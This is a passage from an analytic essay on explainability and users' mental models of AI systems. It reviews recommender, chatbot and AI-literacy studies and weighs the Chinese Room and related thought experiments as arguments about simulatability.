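where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A program with four out of six equally weighted mechanisms has an S of 0.67 and a ratio of about 0.49, and they count anything below 1 as highly structural. One could score a person's mental model of the loan tree in a similar way, by how many of the four rules she knows. In both cases the result depends on what the researcher puts on the list and how much weight each item gets.

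The table shows what the words would pick out in the case of the loan tree.

| Whose terms | Functional | The contrasting term |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Knowing how to submit an application and read the result | Structural: knowing the four rules and how they lead to a decision |
| Lombrozo | Knowing that the tree is there to avoid bad loans | Mechanistic: knowing that it compares three numbers with cutoffs |
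| Creel | Knowing that the program applies the four rules | Structural: knowing how the code applies them |
| Páez | Knowing which applicants the tree tends to approve | Objectual: grasping how the tree works as a whole |
| Da Pelo and colleagues | The tree approves the same people as a human loan officer | Structural: it reaches its decisions in the same way as the officer |

Someone who knows the four rules but has never seen the code has a structural mental model in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, but only functional transparency in Creel's. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything this person knows and still disagree on whether to call it structural or functional.

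## What the music recommender studies showed

Kieras and Bovair's control panel worked the same way for everyone, so an instructor could teach the right procedure for each fault. A music recommender adapts to its user's tastes, so only the user can tell when it plays the wrong songs. Kulesza and colleagues call correcting such a program "debugging", and in 2012 they tested whether people debug better when they know how the program works.

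### Five days with AuPair

AuPair was a program that ran personal radio stations. A user started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played similar music from a library of more than 36,000 songs. The user could then rate songs, report that one was too mellow, set the station to favor garage rock, or ban music from the 1980s.

The researchers recruited 62 people, only one of whom knew any computer science, and split them at random into two groups. The 32 people in the usage group had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. The 30 in the mechanism group had the same tutorial plus another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked. This covered what it could measure in an audio file, where it got its descriptions of artists (music charts and Facebook pages, for example), and how it determined that two artists were similar.

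AuPair measured similarity with tf-idf, a common measure of how informative a word is about a text. In its usual form, tf-idf multiplies the number of times a word appears in descriptions of an artist by log(N/n), where N is the number of artists and n is the number whose descriptions contain the word. AuPair had about 5,300 artists. If "oldies" appeared in the descriptions of 1,000 of them, its multiplier would be log₁₀(5.3), or 0.72. If "Merseybeat" appeared in the descriptions of 20, its multiplier would be 2.42. Someone who understands this has a reason to steer a station with "Merseybeat" rather than "oldies".

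After the tutorial, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as getting the station to play more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many of the options they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. The score was

score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

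where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who gets four questions right with confidence 4, 4, 3 and 2, and two wrong with confidence 3 and 1, scores 13 − 4 = 9. The possible range is −24 to +24. The formula rewards boldness, since a hesitant person who gets all six right with confidence 1 scores only 6. But the researchers also compared the groups without the confidence values and got nearly identical results.

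Participants then went home and used AuPair as they liked, for at least two hours in total. On day 5 they came back and answered the same questions.

### Better answers without more satisfaction

The mechanism group scored significantly higher on both day 1 and day 5, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. People therefore kept what they had learned in a short lesson, and the usage group didn't catch up by using the program.

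Kulesza and colleagues asked people how sure they were that their own account of AuPair was accurate. The usage group's average rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the mechanism group's fell from 5.6 to 5.3. By day 5 the two groups were about equally confident, although the usage group still gave worse answers.

The lesson may also have made people more confident with computers generally. On a standard questionnaire about solving problems with unfamiliar software, 22 of the 30 people in the mechanism group improved over the five days, compared with 16 of the 32 in the usage group. The researchers tested the mechanism group's result against an even split and found a significant difference. Comparing the two groups directly seems more relevant, and that difference narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold (p is about 0.06).

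These results don't show that people who understood AuPair got better music from it. Only the listener can judge that, so the researchers asked people how satisfied they were with their playlists and whether adjusting the program had been worth the effort. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people with sounder mental models didn't report more satisfaction or more benefit from their effort. The researchers did find some links with *improvement*, a person's day 5 score minus their day 1 score.

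| Relationship | Variation explained | p |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness on day 5 and satisfaction | 2% | 0.27 |
| Improvement and satisfaction | 6% | 0.053 |
| Improvement and feeling that the effort was worth it | 7% | 0.04 |
| Improvement and spending less time on AuPair | 7% | 0.03 |
| Improvement and number of adjustments and checks, mechanism group | 15% | 0.03 |
| The same, usage group | 0% | 0.95 |

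The third result in the table, an R² of 0.07, leaves 93% of the differences between people unexplained. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that those who improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction". The p-value of 0.053 for satisfaction does not support a claim that strong.

Improvement is also an awkward measure, because a person who goes from −4 to 6 has improved more than one who goes from 18 to 20 but still understands less. Since the group averages hardly moved, some people's gains must have roughly cancelled out other people's losses. With only six questions, a few lucky or unlucky guesses could account for many of these changes.

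It is also unclear which way the influence ran, since people might have understood AuPair better because they had adjusted it more. Kulesza and colleagues reply that the usage group should then have shown the same link, and it didn't. This argument is reasonable, but with groups of about 30, even the gap between 15% and 0% could be due to chance. Satisfaction also depended on things that understanding the system could not change. AuPair had about 5,300 artists, while the commercial service Pandora had over 80,000, and one participant called the system excellent but the selection poor.

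### What the six questions measured

All six questions were about which action would get a desired result, so they tested functional rather than structural knowledge. A person who knew only the tip "use rare words" could answer a question about steering a station as well as someone who understood tf-idf. The researchers also asked people to describe how they thought AuPair made its decisions, but they based the soundness scores on the multiple-choice questions.

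The result still has some value. If learning how AuPair works helps people choose the right action, then structural teaching improves functional knowledge, much as Kieras and Bovair's diagram helped people find procedures for themselves. But the extra lesson may have taught people the answers more directly. Kulesza and colleagues chose its content by going through every action a user could take and describing how the program would respond, and each question was about one type of action.

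The mechanism group also had twice as much tutorial time. A fairer comparison would have given the usage group another 15 minutes of advice on which controls work best, without the reasons. If that group had done just as well on the questions, the benefit would have come from extra teaching of any kind. To find out whether people had a structural model, the researchers could have added a control that neither group had seen and asked what it would do.

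### Seventeen listeners and four kinds of explanation

In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues replaced the human tutor with printed explanations and asked how sound and how complete these need to be. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each named five artists and then listened to up to eight songs chosen by a new program. It worked like this:

1. From 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, find the 15 whose listening best matches the five artists.
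2. Take the 20 other artists these people play most, and the 25 most popular songs by each.
3. Have 100 decision trees vote on whether the participant would like each of the 500 songs, using features such as loudness and tempo.
4. Recommend the eight songs with the most certain approval.

Each participant saw one of four mixes of soundness and completeness.

| Soundness / completeness | People | Reasons given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Chart of the whole process |
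|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium / medium | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | No |
| High / low | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low / high | 4 | A tree with a single question | 15 | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why the program had recommended it. Their scores, from 0 to 10, depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made during the session and in a final questionnaire. These scores come much closer to measuring a structural model than the 2012 questions did, but they do not measure whether people could use their knowledge to get better songs.

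People who saw the most sound and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores. Most people who saw explanations of medium soundness and completeness scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected this mix to work best and the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people. Scores were also among the lowest for people who saw sound but incomplete explanations. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, but more complete explanations also gave people more correct facts to repeat, which would raise their scores under this method.

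Low soundness damaged trust the most. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group that saw single-question trees. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations always mentioned loudness and never energy or other features. She was right to be suspicious, because the program used many features. But people couldn't tell what was wrong with an explanation. The group given complete but unsound explanations wrongly rated them as slightly more sound than complete.

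All 17 participants had a sheet that listed every feature the program could use, but each of them at some point assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman who had read the sheet several times still asked whether the program used lyrics, and she had to read it again to see that it didn't. A complete explanation evidently doesn't guarantee a complete mental model, because people fill in what they expect a music recommender to use.

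A study of seventeen people is enough to show that a mistake like this can happen, and the interviews suggest how, but it is too small to show how much better one mix is than another. If the explanations had made no difference, the chance that the high/high group would get at least three of the top four scores is about 2%. But the researchers hadn't predicted that this group would do best, and the chance that any one of the groups would do so well is about 12%, so the study is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. It also provides no evidence that understanding makes people happier with the product. Participants with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs.

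### What people need to know about an AI partner

Later researchers have looked at what people can do with an AI system as well as what they can say about it. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) studied a game in which a program called WordBot gives one-word hints and a person guesses the word. Among 89 online players, those who had played ten rounds understood WordBot no better than those who had played five. This fits the finding that people didn't learn how AuPair worked just by using it.

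Players who won more often had more accurate ideas about WordBot. The others were more likely to believe that it remembered earlier games, which it never did, and that it adjusted its hints after wrong guesses, which it rarely did. Understanding WordBot may have helped players win, or winning may have given them better evidence about how it behaves.

Gero and colleagues also argue that knowing what technology a system uses isn't enough to know its behaviour. WordBot had access to a database that listed Paris as the capital of France and home of the Eiffel Tower. Someone who knew this would expect good hints for "Paris", but WordBot offered "city", "usa" and "plant". A correct structural model can lead to a wrong prediction if it leaves out how well the parts work.

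Explanations can deal with this by covering when a system succeeds and fails. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, paired people with an AI helper in a small version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Players could choose when to use the helper, which was good in some situations and bad in others. The explanations replayed its actions, identified the conditions that led to each one, and showed its estimate of how well it would do. After seeing them, people understood the helper better and scored better with it. The researchers found no evidence of improvement without explanations. However, the explanations helped by showing people when to rely on the helper, which is arguably part of knowing how to use it.

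A functional model alone can matter a great deal. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, had 63 people ask one of three chatbots about the rules for business travel. One chatbot gave a single direct answer to each question, another led people through a fixed series of questions, and an adaptive one varied the number of questions it asked according to the user's wording. Participants first said what they expected a chatbot to understand and how they expected it to reply.

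Users' expectations often contradicted each other, and users did worse when the chatbot didn't match what they expected. For example, those who expected a long exchange or a personalised answer were less successful with the chatbot that answered in one go. Vanderlyn and colleagues' adaptive chatbot adjusted to users without trying to correct their expectations or requiring them to learn how it worked. People found what they needed in 77% of conversations with it, compared with 57% for direct answers and 44% for the fixed series. Adapting to users is an alternative to explanation for people who only want an answer, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to check whether the answer was right.

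### Teaching people how language models work

Several recent experiments have taught people how a language model works and then tested what they did with one. The results are mixed.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave a randomly chosen group of high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. They followed the wrong advice in 52.1% of cases, and the text didn't significantly reduce this. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, students who had read the text were also more likely to ignore correct advice. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

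A longer course with practice was more successful. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French school on how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils also practised judging answers and improving their questions to the model. Two days later, the researchers gave six science problems to 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't, and had them solve the problems with a chatbot. They suggested a question to ask for each problem, and half of these questions left out important information.

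Pupils who had attended accepted the poor questions 52% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, against 10.3. The gain is modest, and the school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may already have differed. Clerc and colleagues also taught the mechanism and the practical skills together, so the pupils could have learned to ask follow-up questions without knowing anything about how a language model works.

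In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 students on an introductory programming course train a small language model in a web browser. Afterwards, the students were more likely to attribute a model's strange output to its data and training, and less likely to describe the model as if it were a person. This is good evidence that a short activity can improve a structural model, but it doesn't show whether these students would use a language model any better.

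*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tests the two types of mental model most directly. Forty-eight people who knew little about AI writing assistants used one to write a job application letter. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generated the suggestions, how the program filtered them, and how the user's text affected them. The assistant offered up to five suggestions whenever a writer asked for help, and the researchers had it put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five.

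The structural group learned more. For instance, 79% knew that the program filtered its suggestions, compared with 21% of the functional group. The researchers expected the structural group to catch more mistakes, but its finished letters contained more errors. It also accepted more faulty suggestions, about 3.3 per 300 words compared with 1.8. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, edited them or gave the assistant instructions, and the researchers rated both groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

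Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest overtrust, meaning that people who have heard a competent explanation of a system may assume that the system is competent too. The structural group did rate the assistant as easier to use, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they compared.

Differences in native language may also explain why the structural group accepted more mistakes. Two thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group, and native speakers may find it easier to spot bad grammar. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in accepted mistakes fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). In their pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and 11% of those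 that the structural group accepted. This evidence is too weak to conclude that structural knowledge makes people careless.

The experiment shows that people can know more about how a system works without benefiting from it. Kieras and Bovair would have predicted this, because nobody could infer from the video which suggestions contained a mistake. The mistakes came from an extra step that the researchers had added and the video didn't cover, and a writer needed good English to spot them. Structural knowledge would be more likely to help if the fault had a cause that people could work out. For example, a writer might notice that every suggestion was about the wrong job and realise that an old instruction was still affecting the model's output.

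## The Chinese Room as an argument about explanation

In several of these experiments, people learned how a program works but used it no better than before. Sokol and Flach consider the opposite case, in which a person can use a model, or even reproduce its outputs, without understanding it. They cite Searle's Chinese Room in support. That thought experiment was about whether computers understand language, so it is not obvious what it implies for a refused loan applicant trying to understand a model.

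### Inside the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs that answered questions about stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written one that stored background information about restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand stories. Searle calls this position strong AI. He has no objection to weak AI, which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

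To test strong AI, he asks what it would be like to run such a program himself. He knows no Chinese and imagines himself locked in a room, where the following happens:

1. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
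3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules about which symbols to hand back in response.

The people outside call the first batch a "script" (the background information), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

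A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German. But he says that he doesn't understand Chinese at all, and that the computer doesn't either.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gives a more general version of the argument:

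1. Programs are formal. They manipulate symbols by rules that make no reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election, for example, is about something in the world.
3. Form is not sufficient for content. Manipulating symbols doesn't by itself give anyone their meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The Chinese Room is meant to show that form isn't sufficient for content. Searle adds that the man might read the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the rules makes either reading the correct one.

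Searle's conclusion is about what a machine understands. He argues only that running the right program would not be enough for a machine to think. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine out of something else.

### From the machine to the explainee

Sokol and Flach apply the Chinese Room to the person who receives an explanation. They liken it to a functional mental model, which is knowing how to use a system but not how it works. They also cite it when they say that a person can replicate a transparent process without understanding the underlying phenomenon, so simulatability doesn't guarantee understanding. They conclude from Searle's argument that recitation isn't comprehension. A student who memorises a textbook may pass an exam and still be unable to solve related problems that aren't in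 the book.

The student is quite different from the man in the room, because she fails as soon as the questions change, while he can answer any question in Chinese, including new ones. A harder exam would show that she doesn't understand, but only a question in English, such as what the story was about, would show that he doesn't.

This matters because Sokol and Flach propose to check people's understanding by questioning them, as teachers do. If someone can step through a model, asking them for more outputs would not test their understanding, just as asking the man in the room for more Chinese would not test his. The questions need to use different terms from the model's. For example, a clerk who has learned to write "0" whenever the first number exceeds 40 could be asked whether a person who is deep in debt would get a loan.

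The claim about replication bears most directly on simulatability. Sokol and Flach don't set out their reasoning step by step, but it can be put like this:

1. A person can carry out a model's calculations correctly by rote.
2. Someone who does this may be unable to say why the output follows from the input, or what would change it.
3. A model is explainable to a person only if she can say these things.
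4. Therefore, a model can be simulatable for a person without being explainable to her.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to reject it has to find a fault in one of the steps.

### Running a model by rote

People can clearly run a model by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that the mathematician Alan Turing discussed in 1948. A person could follow the instructions without knowing how to play chess, or even that "N–QB7" was a move in a game. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study did something similar when they ran models whose inputs were called a, b and c.

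It is less clear that such a person couldn't say what would change the output. Anyone who can run a model on one input can also run it on another. Suppose a clerk has just worked through the 13-parameter loan network for the refused applicant, with no idea what the numbers stand for. She put in 28 and 35 and got −0.5, and she knows that anything below zero means "refuse". To see what difference the first number makes, she changes 28 to 29 and starts again:

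1. Unit A: 0.5 × 29 − 0.4 × 35 + 2 = 2.5.
2. Unit B: −0.2 × 29 + 0.3 × 35 − 1 = 3.7.
3. Unit C: 0.1 × 29 − 0.2 × 35 + 3 = −1.1, which becomes 0.
4. Output: 1.5 × 2.5 − 1 × 3.7 + 2 × 0 + 0.4 = 0.45, so the network approves.

If she keeps 28 and changes 35 to 34, she gets 0.4, which again means approval. In 44 operations she has found two ways for the applicant to get the loan. Many refusal letters provide less information than this. She can answer any other "what if this number were different?" question in the same way.

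The clerk can't easily answer some questions this way. Suppose a regulator asks whether the four-rule loan tree ever refuses people who earn more than 100,000. If the clerk finds such a refusal among the cases she tries, she can say yes, but she can't say no until she has tried every case. Someone who looks at the rules can see at once that the tree refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40%, whatever they earn.

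Whether the clerk can say why an output follows depends on the model. The loan tree's steps are the reason for its output, and the clerk can hardly check that 28 is less than 30, that 3 is less than 5, and that no other rule approves the applicant without seeing why the tree refuses her. The network's steps derive −0.5 but don't give a reason that most people would accept. The clerk could say that unit B lowered the score by 3.9, but not what unit B responds to or why that should count against anyone.

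Some people can run some models without learning why the output follows. That is enough for the argument, which is meant to show only that simulatability doesn't guarantee explainability. It doesn't show that working through a model contributes nothing to understanding it. Searle relies on a case where the person understands no Chinese at all, whereas someone who has just worked through the loan tree understands a good deal about it.

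### Whether explainability requires more than running the model

How much a person needs to be able to say about a model depends on why she wants the explanation. A defence attorney checking a client's risk score only needs to repeat the calculation and compare the results. An applicant refused a loan needs to know which changes to her inputs would get it approved, though she could also find this out by running the model. A developer repairing the network needs to know what its units are doing, and he can't learn this by running it by rote.

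Sokol and Flach can avoid this objection because they define explainability as whatever leads to understanding. If understanding includes being able to say why, the requirement is true by definition, but then the argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the definition. Churchland and Churchland (1990) made a similar complaint about Searle in *Could a Machine Think?*. They argued that his premise about form and content was "already carrying 90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, and that he was therefore assuming most of what he wanted to prove.

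The argument also doesn't refute Lipton's definition of simulatability, which seems to be its target. Lipton requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once, which rules out someone who follows one line at a time and forgets each as she moves to the next. He also says that stepping through the calculations is necessary for full understanding but doesn't say it is sufficient, so he could agree with Sokol and Flach that it isn't enough.

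The argument works against anyone who measures simulatability only by whether people get the right output, as Slack and colleagues did. Their participants could get every output right without considering the model as a whole.

### What the man in the room lacks

Even if the argument about rote execution succeeds, the Chinese Room may not be a good illustration of it or of functional mental models. The table compares the man in the room with several people who deal with the loan tree.

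| Person | Has the rules | Can get the right outputs | Knows what the inputs and outputs mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man in the room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone who knows only how to submit an application | No | Only by submitting it | Yes |
| Someone who steps through the tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who steps through the tree with its inputs called x, y and z and its outputs 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

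A person with a functional model is nearly the opposite of the man in the Chinese Room. She knows what a loan is and what a refusal means but has never seen the rules, while he has the whole rulebook but doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. Sokol and Flach say that a functional model needn't involve understanding the "underlying mechanism", but the mechanism is the one thing the man knows thoroughly. Their comparison holds only loosely, in that both people perform well while failing to understand something.

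The person in the last row, who steps through a tree with meaningless labels, is the best match for the man in the room. The room therefore fits the step-through sense of simulatability much better than it fits functional models. In Lipton's terms, though, this person is missing decomposability, which requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. If the lender told her the names of the inputs and outputs, she would be in the same position as the person one row up. A Chinese dictionary could give the man the same kind of help.

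The man in the room and the explainee also fail to understand different things. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but an explainee is supposed to understand the model, which corresponds to the rulebook in Searle's story. Searle says that he understands the English rules as well as any native speaker would. He writes of a version in which the symbols secretly control a robot, "I don't understand anything except the rules for symbol manipulation". If asked whether he understood the program, he could have answered yes, at least for each individual rule.

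Sokol and Flach could reply that they were talking about the "underlying phenomenon", and that the phenomenon behind a loan model is lending. The comparison is much closer on this reading. A doctor could step through the pneumonia model perfectly and have no idea why it assigns asthmatic patients a lower risk. But the doctor would then be missing knowledge of medicine, or of the history of the data, and someone who calls a model simulatable isn't claiming that it teaches people those things.

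Searle's reasoning works better if it starts from the lender's computer. The computer performs every step of the network's calculation, but few people would say that this makes it understand the network. A person who did exactly the same and nothing more would have no better claim to understand it. This version doesn't depend on Chinese or on what the inputs mean. Its weak point is the assumption that the person does nothing more. People who work through a calculation tend to notice things, such as that the debt ratio always counts against the applicant in unit A, and they resemble the computer less as they notice more.

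### Memorising the rules

The systems reply has some bearing on explanations, unlike most replies to Searle, which concern whether machines can think. Its proponents concede that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that he is only part of a larger system, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system does understand.

Searle answers that the man could learn the rules and symbols by heart, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He would know that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but not that one of the words refers to hamburgers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics respond that his head would then contain something like two people, only one of whom understands Chinese.

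This response fails as a defence of simulatability because an explanation is for a particular person. If the applicant works through her refusal with a printout and a calculator and still doesn't understand it, it doesn't help her that she, the printout and the calculator understand it collectively. It also wouldn't help her if a second mind in her head understood the model but never told her.

Searle's answer about memorising, however, works less well for models than for Chinese. If the applicant memorises the four rules of the loan tree, she has a structural mental model of it, and the tree has no hidden meaning for her to miss. Memorising the network's 13 parameters would give her much less.

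Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* points out that what the man learns depends on the book he memorises. Suppose the book tells him to translate each message into English, think of a reply, and translate it back, and the rest is a manual of Chinese vocabulary and grammar. Anyone who memorised that book would learn Chinese, because it would link each symbol to a word they already knew, such as "dog".

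Levesque doesn't discuss explanations of models, but one could draw the same contrast between two kinds of explanation. A list of the network's weights is like the book Searle imagines. An explanation that connects the inputs to things the applicant knows about, such as her salary and her credit card bill, is more like the manual. If a lender sent one kind to each of two applicants and they memorised what they received, they could still understand very different amounts.

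### Speed and scale

Churchland and Churchland suggest that our judgement of the Chinese Room may be distorted because a person following a rulebook by hand is very slow. They illustrate this with a story about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their story, a sceptic moves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so the sceptic concludes that such waves can't be light. In fact the magnet is moving too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce waves that the eye can detect.

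In the same way, they argue, manipulating symbols might amount to understanding even though a man shuffling paper seems to understand nothing. They don't believe that the room understands Chinese, but they object that Searle can't know from imagining it that no arrangement of symbols could ever be enough. Searle replies that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which scientists could investigate, while symbols considered purely as symbols have no effect except to determine the program's next step.

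Speed matters for explanations in a more ordinary way, because it limits how many cases someone can try. The clerk needed 22 operations to answer one "what if" question about the small network. To see how the output changes as income rises from 20,000 to 40,000 in steps of 1,000, she would need 21 runs, or about eight minutes at one operation a second. For the linear model with 100,000 inputs, the same 21 runs would take about seven weeks, and she would probably give up before she saw a pattern. Someone who realised that the model was a weighted sum could skip the runs and work out the effect of any pay rise from the weight on income.

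This example separates running a model from understanding it better than the Chinese Room does, because both people can eventually give the same answers about income but differ in how much work they need to do. It also suggests that a faster method could change what a person understands. If a computer did the 21 runs instantly and drew a graph, she would see a straight line and might well guess the rest without stepping through any of the runs herself.

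Dividing the work among many people also makes it faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1961 Russian story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium, each doing simple calculations with binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. If 50,000 people could evenly split the 500 years of arithmetic behind one token from an eight-billion-parameter language model, they would finish in under four days.

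People would then have worked through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time, but no one would have understood the model or even seen much of it. Lipton's definition handles this case correctly because it concerns what a single person can do. The stadium example still shows that the number of operations is not the only obstacle to understanding a large model.

### Answers from a table

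The man in the room at least follows a procedure, but Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published a year after Searle's paper, describes a machine that does hardly any processing. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and again prints the next line.

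The machine could hold an hour's sensible conversation on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disagrees and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows it isn't intelligent.

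Block applies the same reasoning to people, which makes his argument easier to transfer to explanations than Searle's. He imagines a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly but may know almost nothing about chess. An applicant could similarly "predict" the lender's decisions by typing each case into the lender's website and reporting the result. She would score 100% on any test of forward or counterfactual simulation, but nobody would say she understood the model.

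She could also use a table. Suppose the lender records debt ratios as whole percentages from 0 to 100, incomes in whole thousands from 0 to 200, and years in the job from 0 to 50. That makes 101 × 201 × 51 = 1,035,351 possible applicants. A table of the tree's decision on each one, with fifty to a page, would fill about 21,000 pages. She could look up any decision, and the effect of any change, without comparing anything with a cutoff, and she would predict exactly as well as someone who knew the four rules.

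This is a stronger objection to defining explainability as correct prediction than anything in the Chinese Room, because the two people give identical answers and only one of them knows how the tree works. It doesn't apply to defining explainability as being able to step through a model, since the person with the table never steps through the tree. Block's claim is more modest than Searle's. He allows that a machine could be intelligent if its designers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. He says his own machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

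Levesque doubts that we can learn much from such tables, because most of them couldn't exist. He replaces the Chinese Room with a Summation Room, where a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums. One possible book, Book A, is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until he reaches a page with the answer, without doing any addition. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰.

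Book B is no longer than a pamphlet. Its instructions amount to this:

1. To combine two digits, look up the row for one and the column for the other in a table of 100 entries.
2. To combine a digit with a three-digit running total, use the table on the last digit of the total, then carry leftwards.
3. Do this for all twenty digits in a column.
4. Start with the rightmost column. Write down the last digit of its total, carry the rest to the next column, and continue to the left.

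This takes 600 lookups in a very small table, compared with 20 choices in an impossibly large one. In Lipton's terms, Book A requires less work for each answer but fails completely on size. Levesque argues that anyone who follows Book B is really adding. He thinks any other book that worked and could physically exist would also have to take the numbers apart and recombine the pieces, and that we would call this addition too. Since conversation in Chinese is far more complex than addition, he doubts that any book could let Searle converse in Chinese without understanding it. If Levesque is right, a man who memorised a book good enough to answer every question would have learned Chinese.

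The step from addition to Chinese is large, and it rests mainly on the idea that harder tasks are harder to fake. But the example of Book B is useful even without that step. Levesque says that the person who follows it may not realise that he is adding, and may never have heard of addition. He knows how to add, but he couldn't say what the procedure is for or why the carrying works. Many children are in a similar position. This example is much closer than the Chinese Room to what Sokol and Flach want to say about simulatability, because the person doesn't understand the very procedure he is carrying out.

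Levesque's point about size also limits what one can infer from correct predictions. The million-row loan table could easily exist, so perfect predictions don't prove that a person knows the tree's rules. For larger models, no such table could exist. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible forms, so anyone who could correctly predict a classifier's output for all of them would have to be using a method rather than a table.

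The method might still be a poor guide to the model. An answer to an addition problem is wrong if a single digit is wrong, which leaves little room for shortcuts. But a classifier may have only two possible outputs, and people can usually do well on a test without predicting every output correctly. The broker who expects the bank to reject anyone with a debt ratio above 50% is usually right, even though he has no table and no knowledge of the network.

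## Defining explainability by the person's understanding or by the model's form

The broker can predict most of the bank's rejections, but he doesn't understand its network. His predictions wouldn't be enough for Sokol and Flach, who define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". Other researchers define explainability or interpretability by features of the model, such as how few rules it has or whether a higher income can ever count against an applicant. Someone applying Sokol and Flach's definition has to find out what a person has understood, while examining the model is often enough for the other definitions.

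### Reasoning, transparency and background knowledge

Sokol and Flach summarise their definition in an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". On this account, explainability is the process of reaching understanding by reasoning about transparent information, given what the explainee already knows. The equation's terms have no units, so nobody can calculate anything with it, but it lists what an explanation needs.

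The loan tree's four published rules provide the transparency. The applicant needs background knowledge of how to read a tree and what a debt ratio is. She reasons by following her own figures down to rule 4 and seeing that a higher income or more time in the job would have changed the result. She would have nothing to reason about if the lender kept the rules secret. If she had the rules but had never heard of a debt ratio, she could follow them without learning much about her refusal.

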